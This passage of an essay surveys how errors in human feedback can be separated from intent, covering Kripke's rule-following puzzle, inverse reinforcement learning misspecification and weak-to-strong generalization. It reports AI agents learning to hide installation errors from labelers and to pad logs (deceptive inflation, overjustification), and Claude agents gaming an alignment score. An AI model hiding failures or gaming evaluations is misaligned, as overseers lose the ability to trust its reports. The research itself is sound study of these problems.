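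Armstrong's more technical argument concerned a person's bias function, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. A sensible pair determines both the policy and this function, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the two together. It must therefore be longer than a description of the policy alone, unless the biases can be calculated simply from the policy. Armstrong compared this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into only the first.

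Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the behavior, it produces the biases too, without adding any length. Armstrong conceded that a simple calculation might exist, but said that someone would have to show it, and that the fact that nobody had found one was evidence against it.

Kokotajlo seems right that Conjecture 9 remains a conjecture after this exchange. The bias function supports it better than complexity alone, but that argument assumes there is no short way to get from behavior to bias, which Armstrong did not prove. Kokotajlo did not prove the alternative either, and suspected for other reasons that Occam's razor was insufficient. A better theory of the mind might describe many interacting parts, none of them obviously the planner or the reward function. People would then have to debate which parts an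 AI system should serve and which it should improve on.

Proposition 8 doesn't depend on Conjecture 9. Kokotajlo objected that if a double reversal defeats Occam's razor here, it should defeat it everywhere, since any theory has a twin with two cancelling minus signs. But in physics, we can use either theory to make the same predictions and build the same bridges. An AI system that takes its goal from one half of the pair would help Ruth's patients if it chose her account and mislead them if it chose Vera's. Strictly preferring the shorter description might still favor Ruth's account, but only by the few bits it takes to write two minus signs, which is a small margin for such an important choice.

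### Adding badly or computing something else

Philosophers have debated a similar puzzle since Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* in 1982. Someone who has never added a number above 56 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A skeptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because she has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines the quus of two numbers as their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions.

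The skeptic gives Ruth a perfect memory and lets her cite any fact about her mind or behavior, while an observer who has only her labels has far less to go on. The skeptic's conclusion is also more radical than the claim that we can't find out what she meant. In a passage quoted in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's skepticism about rules and meaning*, Kripke writes that not even an omniscient God's knowledge of her could settle what she meant, so it seems there was no fact to find. The usual worry about Ruth is milder because it assumes that she wants something in particular. Armstrong's view is closer to the skeptic's because he regards a person's preferences as an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world.

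A natural reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone mentioned 68 and 57, meaning she would have given that answer if asked, so she must have meant addition. One of Kripke's objections is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is the right answer. But we want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong.

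Smith is in the same position as Ruth, because someone who deliberately computed the function without carrying would give all the same answers.

Kripke also considered the suggestion that she means addition because addition is the simpler hypothesis. He replied that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the skeptic denies that there is any such fact, and simplicity can't supply one. People also don't look for the simplest explanation of their past answers to work out what they mean, since they usually just know that 125 is the right answer.

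The philosopher David Lewis nevertheless defended something close to simplicity. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation of a person's words is the most natural one that fits how the person uses them. Quus is less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra clause for large numbers. Critics doubt that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

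Even if Lewis's principle can rule out quus, it doesn't help with Smith. Quus resembles a target with built-in exceptions, since it is addition with something arbitrary added. Smith's function is addition with a step removed, so it is arguably simpler than addition. The principle would then suggest that Smith means exactly what he computes.

Another philosopher, Jared Warren, counts only the answers a person gives in normal conditions, when clearheaded and not drunk or exhausted. This excludes occasional slips but not Smith's errors, because he forgets to carry even when he is clearheaded.

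A more promising reply appeals to different dispositions. In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve accepts that error refutes the theory Kripke attacked, but argues that the theory was implausibly demanding. A person can mean "prime" by "prime" without being able to tell, for every number, whether it is prime. Båve instead proposes that meaning something consists in being disposed to accept something obvious about it. For addition, one candidate for the obvious claim is that if there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing is of both kinds, there are m + n things in total.

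Smith could pass this test. He may agree that 19 apples and 19 pears make 19 + 19 pieces of fruit, count 38 of them, and admit that 28 was a mistake. Someone who meant the function without carrying would have no reason to correct the answer.

Båve develops the theory in detail only for the concept "and". A person who has this concept will infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" if she considers the inference and has no reason against it. The step is so simple that people don't make the kind of mistake they make in arithmetic. *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* similarly argues that for many ordinary words, nobody could coherently be disposed to make systematic mistakes. If a fluent speaker called every table a "chair" and every chair a "table", we would probably conclude that she had swapped the words, not that she mistook tables for chairs and chairs for tables.

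This approach relies on finding judgments too basic to get wrong, and Ruth's sheet doesn't show which of hers, if any, are that basic.

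## What must be added to separate error from intent

Anyone who knew that Ruth has no medical training and trusts confident people would see many of her approvals as mistakes, but her sheet doesn't include those facts. To separate her errors from her goal, an observer has to add something to the labels. Researchers have tried adding a general model of how people choose, knowledge of what the labeler saw and believed, records of what people do when their goal is already clear, and a small set of trusted labels. Each addition helps if its premise is true, so it matters how wrong the answer becomes when the premise is false.

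### Assuming how people choose

The simplest addition is an assumption about how goals turn into behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior, usually assumes that people always take the best action, that they maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable, or that they are Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and act optimally afterwards, and β is how strongly they favor better actions. The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two answers, with β set to 1.

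If the Boltzmann model is right, unlimited observation of a person in an environment reveals how her goal ranks any two policies there. Applied to labels like Ruth's, the model clearly implies that she wants confident answers.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how wrong a model of a person's behavior can be before the reward inferred with it becomes unusable. The observer has unlimited data but assumes one model while the person follows another. The inferred reward passes the basic test if it always has the same best policies as the true reward, and a stricter test if it always ranks all policies in the same order.

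An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality passes the basic test if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The person's choices don't otherwise have to match the formula. For labels, this means the most common label on each kind of answer must be the right one. Suppose a labeler wants correct answers but approves confident falsehoods 45% of the time. She still rejects them more often than not, so the observer correctly infers that they deserve rejection. If she approved them 55% of the time, the observer would infer the opposite, and Ruth approves them every time.

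The stricter test allows an error only in β. Suppose the labeler who approves 45% of confident falsehoods approves 5% of hedged ones, although she considers the two equally bad. The log-odds of approval are −0.2 and −2.9, so an observer who takes the formula literally concludes that approving a hedged falsehood is about 15 times as bad as approving a confident one. A system that sometimes has to risk a mistake would then prefer confident mistakes to hedged ones.

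The other two models tolerate less error. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the model is wrong in any way. The model with a bonus for unpredictability passes the stricter test only if its sole error is in the size of the bonus.

These results leave open whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that this is not guaranteed when the observer is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future or how the environment responds to actions. In 2023, they had presumed that a small error about discounting would have only a small effect on the reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when one is the exact opposite of the other. However small either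 error is, the distance can be 0.5 or more, and they consider 0.5 very large.

The problem comes from reward shaping, which adds bonuses that a person receives and later gives back. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the true one is 0.98, the inferred reward may include bonuses that cancel exactly at 0.99. At 0.98, a hundredth of each bonus is left over, and because nothing limits the size of the bonuses, the leftovers can outweigh everything the person cares about. The observer could rule out such rewards in advance, as long as the true reward is not among them. Labels on single answers involve no discounting, so they avoid this problem, but it arises when we infer goals from how someone carries out a long task.

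Small errors in behavior can be just as misleading. In any model where behavior changes continuously with the reward, opposite goals can produce almost identical behavior. A labeler whose reward for answer A is 0.01 higher than for B picks A 50.25% of the time, while one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point would make one look like the other. Confusing these two matters little, because neither cares much which answer wins. But a tired labeler who cares a great deal might also choose almost at random, and the same small bias could then make a strong preference look like its opposite.

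Nobody will write down a perfect model of human choice soon. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors and a more accurate one reduced them. The theorems describe the worst case, so improving the model may still be worthwhile, though it is not guaranteed to help.

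### What the labeler saw and believed

Some errors have a specific cause that an observer can model. For example, a labeler may want the right thing and choose sensibly but see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software while a labeler reads the log. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log.

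Let G(s) be the value to the labeler of what really happened, s, and let B(s|o) be the probability she gives to s after seeing the log o. She judges a log by its expected value,

V(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) G(s),

and picks one log over another with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). Ordinary training ignores B and credits V(o) to whatever really happened.

Suppose skipping an installation is worth 0 to her, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the hidden one is harder to fix. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation. An empty log is therefore worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

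| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value inferred by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped the step and reported it | "Skipped" | 0 | 0 |
| The installation failed | An error | −5 | −5 |
| The installation failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |

Ordinary training will teach the agent to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If the labeler suspects that an empty log means the agent did nothing, the agent may also learn to print a long log that she would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. They call this overjustification. They prove that a policy that looks best to the labeler but is not truly best must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees.

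An observer who knows the labeler's beliefs can correct for her mistake. Her choices show that she values an empty log at −0.6 and skipping at 0. If h is the value of a hidden failure, then 0.1h = −0.6, so h = −6.

This works only if the observer is roughly right about her beliefs. An observer who assumes she gives a hidden failure an 11% chance will infer a value of −5.5, which is close enough. An observer who assumes 20% will infer −3, conclude that she prefers hidden failures to visible ones, and again train the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the labeler's choices and beliefs together determine G up to a constant, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred values. This result is more reassuring than those on discounting, although the constant of proportionality can be large.

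The labels often do not determine G, even when the observer's model is perfect. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, and the labeler thinks there is a 10% chance it did. If both kinds of success are worth 10 to her, the log is worth 10. But the log would also be worth 10 if an ordinary success were worth 9 and a success with the command 19, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 = 10. An agent trained on the second goal would always use the command, so it would hide its errors whenever the installation failed.

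In general, the labeler's choices stay the same when we add to G any function that averages to zero under each of her possible beliefs, as long as the result still comes from some reward function. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity. They also construct a case in which a goal that fits the labels perfectly leads to worse behavior than ignoring the labeler's limited view.

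The researchers tested whether training works better when it takes the labeler's beliefs into account, using four simulated settings in which they knew those beliefs. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the settings. Training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. The theory also predicted some ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, so the researchers attribute that success to luck.

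People don't have beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so in the follow-up Lang and Forré model beliefs about a few features, as in their robot-hand example. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the labeler's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the features that can vary in reality. They call such a set of beliefs complete.

Ruth's beliefs are not complete, because she believes every answer is either correct and confident or incorrect and hedged. If we write these two kinds as (1, 1) and (0, 0), her labels reveal only the sum of the values she gives to correctness and confidence. Even an observer who knew exactly what she believed could not tell which of the two she wanted. But if she recognized one hedged answer as correct, perhaps from a leaflet, her beliefs would include (1, 0), and her label on that answer would show which she wanted.

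It is probably impossible to specify a real person's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a rougher model is enough if it is complete and covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the labeler's true beliefs allow. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, since a person's concepts may be simple combinations of those features. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical. Adding features also makes the model more likely to cover the labeler's concepts, but the model then needs more varied beliefs to be complete.

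### Watching people pursue a known goal

An observer might learn how people err instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who instead assumed that the student overvalued short-term pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. But if we already know that a student wanted to finish on time, we can learn about her planning from her lateness. We can then use what we learned to interpret her behavior when we don't know her goal.

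We can separate error from intent by learning what mistakes a person makes in cases where we think we know their goal. This works only if we are right about the goal in those cases and the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in other cases.

Shah and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares had rewards, some of them negative, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The simulated people used six planners, one optimal and five biased. The myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead. Another planner overestimated how likely its moves were to succeed, and a third underestimated it. The last two overvalued immediate rewards. One of them, the naive discounter, did not account for this bias when planning, so it could stop at a small reward on the way to a large one. The other did account for it and planned a detour to avoid the small reward.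 Each of the six planners also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model.

The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to predict a simulated person's moves from those rewards. For 1,000 other grids, they searched for the rewards that would make the network predict the observed moves. They scored each method by the true reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

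A second version used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The first step assumes that people are fairly competent.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known goals | Learn, assuming competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Noisy, otherwise unbiased | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
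| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, and known goals helped most with the noisy discounters. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network outweighed the gain from learning. An exact model of the optimal planner scored 98.1% on that planner, compared with 86.9% for the network. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic as a general verdict, because the same exact model scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the planner, where its assumption was wrong.

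When the researchers removed the assumption of competence and used no known goals, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet on new grids this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed competence. Anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues later avoided the planning network by training a network to infer reward directly from behavior, a method called supervised reward inference. Each training example pairs behavior with the known reward of various situations. The network can treat behavior as a sign of the goal even if the person isn't trying to achieve it.

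They prove that, with enough data, the inferred reward converges to the probability-weighted average of all the rewards that could have produced the observed behavior. A policy that is best for this average reward also has the highest expected true reward, because a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards in different situations. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, that the examples cover every relevant situation, and that the behavior at deployment comes from the same distribution as in training.

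On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method scored close to the maximum for each of the 12 simulated people, and at least as high as the version with known goals. Schwarzer and colleagues then tried it on simulated robot arms. They scored how near the arm, or the object it carried, came to the goal, with 1 meaning it was there throughout. In one test, the demonstrator only gestured toward the place where an object belonged and never picked the object up. The method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward and about zero for methods that imitate demonstrations or assume they are nearly optimal.

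In another test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. This resembles Otto, who always picks the wrong label, but the method still scored 0.93, against 0.96 with the true reward. It generally worked better with consistent errors that it could reverse than with heavy random noise. So a systematic error may be easier to correct than a random one, once we have seen the error alongside the true goal.

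The method needs many tasks whose goals are known. On a harder task where the robot had to pick up an object, it scored 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled situations each, and 0.02 after 80 tasks with 100 each. A change in people's behavior could be worse than a lack of data. If the method were trained on people who point away from their goals, it would confidently send the robot to the wrong side for someone who points toward hers.

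Suppose a company applied this method to Ruth, using health questions that doctors had already answered. If 70% of the confident answers and 40% of the hedged ones were correct, the company would treat her approval of a new answer as a 70% chance that it was correct, and her rejection as a 40% chance. No method could learn more about correctness from her labels, since they contain no information about it except what tone provides. If Tom were labeling, the company might wrongly assume that he wanted correct answers on the practice questions. It would then treat his preference for confident answers as an error and remove it.

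### Trusting some labels and limiting the errors in the rest

We can also make assumptions about the labels instead of the labeler's psychology. For the unreliable reward channel, Everitt and colleagues assume that the observed reward is always true in some safe situations, and that at most q of the remaining, risky situations are corrupt. These assumptions rule out the mirror worlds that force half the maximum regret on every policy, but they are not enough by themselves. If only two of 100 risky situations can be corrupt, an agent that tries to allow for corruption can still lose 99% of the achievable reward in the long run.

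The agent can observe a situation's reward only while in that situation. For example, a robot whose reward sensor breaks in the shower can measure the shower's reward only with the broken sensor. If a situation with corrupt reward has the highest observed reward, nothing the agent sees elsewhere contradicts it.

Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about the shower while standing in the kitchen. Suppose at most one of two situations is corrupt, and the feedback in both gives the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. Any other pair of true rewards would mean that both situations were corrupt, so the feedback must be right. If each situation gave feedback only about itself, the same values would leave three possibilities, because either value could be false.

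They prove that if at most q situations give false reports, an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time, provided it can get a report on each situation's reward from a safe situation or from more than 2q situations. Reports from safe situations are true by assumption. With more than 2q reports, the majority is right because at most q are false. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

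With labelers in place of situations, five would be enough if at most two were ever wrong, but not if three judge by tone. Everitt and colleagues designed the assumption for faulty sensors, whose faults depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. They say that irrational or mistaken human judgments probably need different assumptions. Ruth's case supports this, because the answer causes her error.

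A small set of trusted labels is often more realistic than a cap on errors. Ferrara and colleagues proposed using one to fix the average bias of their annotators, and it can also correct an estimate made from many cheap labels. Suppose an AI labeler approves 70% of 10,000 answers, and we have trusted labels for 100 answers from the same pool. The AI labeler approves 65% of those 100 and the trusted labels approve 50%, so the AI labeler seems to approve about 15 percentage points too many. Subtracting 15 from 70 gives a corrected approval rate of 55%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and we don't need to know why the AI labeler errs to use it.

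Researchers have applied the same correction to training, where each step adjusts the model in the direction that the labels indicate. The corrected direction is right on average, however biased the AI labels are. But it remains noisy if the trusted labels are few, and beyond a certain point more AI labels don't help. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. With n trusted labels and a very large number of AI labels, the best weight for the trusted signal is

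a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is how far the AI labels pull the training direction off course and S is the noise in the trusted labels that the AI labels can't help to predict. The fraction of the bias that remains is 1 − a.

For example, with n = 100 and S = 1, a bias of B = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5, which halves the bias. If B is 0.3, the weight is 0.9 and a tenth of the bias remains. The method estimates these quantities during training. Frankel and colleagues report that, in experiments with language models of up to three billion parameters, it beat earlier ways of combining the two kinds of labels when human labels were scarce.

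The formula measures bias as the difference from the trusted labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If Ruth supplied them, the method would count every correct rejection of a confident falsehood as an error by the AI labeler and train against it. The trusted sample must also resemble the rest of the data, because a hundred easy questions would be little evidence of how the AI labeler handles hard ones.

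### Evidence about how a judgment was made

Economists also need outside information when they judge whether a choice made someone better off. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed setting aside choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options, and using the remaining choices as a guide to what the person wants. They gave the example of American visitors in Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. We can tell that these visitors made a mistake because we know where they looked and what they expected to see. If the evidence of a misunderstanding is wrong, the method discards choices that reflect real preferences.

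Developers could collect similar evidence about labelers, such as how long they took and whether they looked anything up, though this can be ambiguous too. Someone who approves a 1,000-word answer after three seconds has not checked its facts, but three seconds may be enough for a labeler who cares only about tone.

Bets are more informative. Kőszegi and Rabin used a bet on a coin to reveal a mistaken belief. We could similarly offer labelers a dollar for every answer they correctly identify as true, and ask separately whether they approve of it. Ruth would bet on the confident falsehood about antibiotics, which would show that she believes it. If Tom approved that answer but bet against it, we would know that he had not approved it for being correct. This assumes that both of them want the dollar. If Tom also believed the falsehood, his bets would match Ruth's and we would need other evidence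 to tell their goals apart.

A developer could also have a language model read each judgment, along with any reasons the labeler gave, and estimate how much bias affected it. But someone must first decide which influences count as bias, and the model may make the same mistakes as the labeler.

### Whether the checker can be wrong

This last worry applies to every addition. Someone has to decide which labels to trust, what a labeler believed or which choices were mistakes, and that person may err too. Suppose a doctor certifies 100 answers but holds an outdated belief about one drug. Other doctors who went to the same medical school may confirm the error. Certified labels, like any others, fit any goal if we assume the right mistakes, so we may seem to have only moved the problem from Ruth to the doctor.

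Some errors are easier to check than others, even though the objection is right that no certifier is beyond doubt. Trusted labels can correct Ruth even if they are imperfect, as long as they are free of her particular mistake. In a randomized trial of antibiotics for colds, whether patients recover doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounded. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how tidy its comments are. Smith, who forgets to carry when he adds, can check his sum by counting the apples and pears. Each of these checks can go wrong, but usually for different reasons than the original judgment did.

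Checking the facts shows that Ruth approved a falsehood, but it doesn't show whether she would mind. To find that out, we could show her the results of the trial and ask again. As with the medical reference book, we would have to assume that this changed only her beliefs. That assumption is reasonable for a table of trial results, but less reasonable for an hour of persuasion, which may also change what a person wants.

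The cases that are easiest to check may also differ from the ones where we most need help. Developers can verify answers to common health questions and use them to estimate how labelers err on rare diseases, but the estimate is useful only if labelers make the same kinds of mistakes on both. Some disagreements also can't be tested the way a trial tests a treatment. If labelers prefer longer answers and an expert prefers shorter ones, there may be no further fact to show who is mistaken.

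## What models learn from consistently wrong labels

A model's assumptions also affect what it learns from the labels, even when nobody chose those assumptions. An observer can stay undecided between two rules that fit the same labels, but a trained model has to respond to each new question in some way. The rule it follows depends on its earlier training and on how its developers train it on the labels.

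Suppose every confident answer in a batch of health answers is correct, every hedged one is wrong, and a labeler approves the confident ones. A model could learn from this to favor correct answers or confident ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when two features always occur together, the data cannot separate their effects. A model that already knows a lot of medicine might learn to favor correctness, while one that is better at recognizing style might learn to favor confidence. Earlier training sets the odds between these two preferences, and by Bayes' rule the labels leave those odds unchanged.

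Ruth's full sheet, by contrast, includes confident falsehoods that she approved, so the rule "approve correct answers" contradicts some of her labels. Models sometimes learn the rule anyway, especially when training is short. Learning it is an improvement if Ruth filled in the sheet and a failure if Tom did.

### One set of labels, two sets of values

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They then scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

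The same difference appears in ten leading public reward models, and in the original language models before any preference training. In one training run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third and then stayed the same. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from both others.

The test used very short answers and the training experiments covered only two kinds of value, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But the comparisons probably contained little about whether love is greater than freedom, and on questions they didn't resolve, the result depended on the starting model. The labels do not show which of the two results is closer to what the labelers wanted.

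### Students that outperform their teachers

The most hopeful evidence comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models much more capable than themselves, and studied a version of the problem in which a small model takes the place of the people. They first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labeled new items, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

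PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

In one experiment on recognizing photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's labels was right 64.2% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels was right 74.9% of the time. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels, whereas a student that only imitated its teacher would have closed none of it.

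The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
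| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Recovery was worst on the last task, the one developers use to train reward models. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues improved recovery by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

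The students did well because they already had many abilities relevant to the tasks, and the labels only had to indicate which ones to use. They could beat their teachers only by failing to fit some of the labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting a teacher's labels should lead to perfect imitation and a recovery of zero. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on preferences, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

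*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small simulation. With 75 labels, the student fit them all and did about as well as its teacher. With 2,000, it did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it generalized well early in training but got worse when trained too long.

According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations gave the student one of three advantages: it can represent more than the teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. Each advantage comes from the student or its training, so it would make the student depart from Tom's labels as well as Ruth's.

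Better methods can recover much more. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap with a pair of small Qwen models. Claude agents then worked for another five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how these agents had an evaluation server. Computing the recovered share requires correct answers, so those answers influenced which methods the agents kept, even though the student never trained on them. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

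### Errors that follow a rule

How much a student improves on its teacher depends on which labels the teacher gets wrong, not only on how many. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers for science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features available to the students, so a student could reproduce any teacher's labels exactly. The teachers learned from 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000. Students trained on those labels barely improved on their teachers.

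The researchers then flipped enough of the correct labels at random to match the accuracy of the teachers' labels. This time the students were much more accurate than the labels they were trained on. In a third version, they added random errors to one teacher's labels. The student's accuracy was close to the teacher's accuracy before the errors were added, so the student had averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

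They also planted errors in the language datasets. Each version had the same number of wrong labels but on different items, such as random items, the longest questions, or those the strong model was least sure about. Recovery varied widely. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. With random errors, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

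In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every question with an opinion that always matched the teacher's label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then predict every label by agreeing with the stated opinion.

| Training method | Gap recovered on the original questions | Gap recovered with the opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 20% | 0.2% |
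| With the reward for confidence | About 80% | 4.6% |

These students had the same kind of prior knowledge as before and learned from equally accurate labels. The only change was an easy cue that predicted the labels better than the truth did. Tone is such a cue in Ruth's labels, since it predicts every one of them. Real cues are usually harder to spot than a sentence that states the label, so this is a worst case, but it shows that a model that knows the right answers may still not learn to give them.

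According to research reviewed in *Shape of Thought* (2025), neural networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorize exceptions, so random errors often have little effect on training. That helps with a labeler whose finger slips. It may not help with Ruth, because her error is a consistent pattern, and stopping training early only prevents a model from learning what it would have learned late. The review also cites evidence that many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as a single miscalculation, do little harm to language models, but even a few logical errors that corrupt all the later steps do real damage.

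### Which errors a student inherits

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes which of a teacher's errors a student copies when both are linear models. The student copies the teacher's error on the patterns it learns, and the error is much smaller on the rest. Anything the teacher cannot represent also limits the student. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in another simplified setting, that training on biased labels does not generally recover the target, even with unlimited data.

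*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the value of a teacher depends on the student. In one example, each item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The teacher labels each item 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true value is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

| True value | Teacher's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
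|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

If the first is true, v was something the teacher got right, and the student loses it. If the second is true, v was part of the teacher's error, and the student does better without it. The teacher's labels and the trained student are the same in both cases. Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, any method of predicting whether the student will beat the teacher is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A limited number of correct labels can show which case is true, and the number needed depends on how much uncertainty the other evidence leaves.

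The data that the teacher labels matter too. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider tasks such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Let a be the share of unusual backgrounds in the teacher's training data, b the share in the student's, and t the share in the test. If the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the teacher's, the two errors are proportional to

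- teacher: p + (t − a)²m
- student: 1 + (b − a)²m

where m measures how different the two kinds of background are, and p, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the teacher's representation is. The first term in each line comes from random noise in the teacher's own training labels, and the second from its reliance on backgrounds.

The student always reduces the first term. Suppose p = 2, m = 20, and half the test pictures have unusual backgrounds. If such pictures made up 40% of both the teacher's data and the student's, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 1. If they made up only 10% of the student's data, the student's error is 2.8, so it does worse than its teacher however many pictures it sees.

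Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with several pretrained vision models. When a teacher had learned from unbalanced data, its students outperformed it on average if their own data were equally unbalanced. Giving the students more balanced data reduced the improvement. A method that retrained students on the items they were most confident about raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

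This is encouraging, but the teachers in the theory are easier to correct than Ruth. They make mistakes because they had too few labels, and would learn the task perfectly with enough of them. Ruth would still judge answers by their tone however many more she saw.

### When training strengthens a preference

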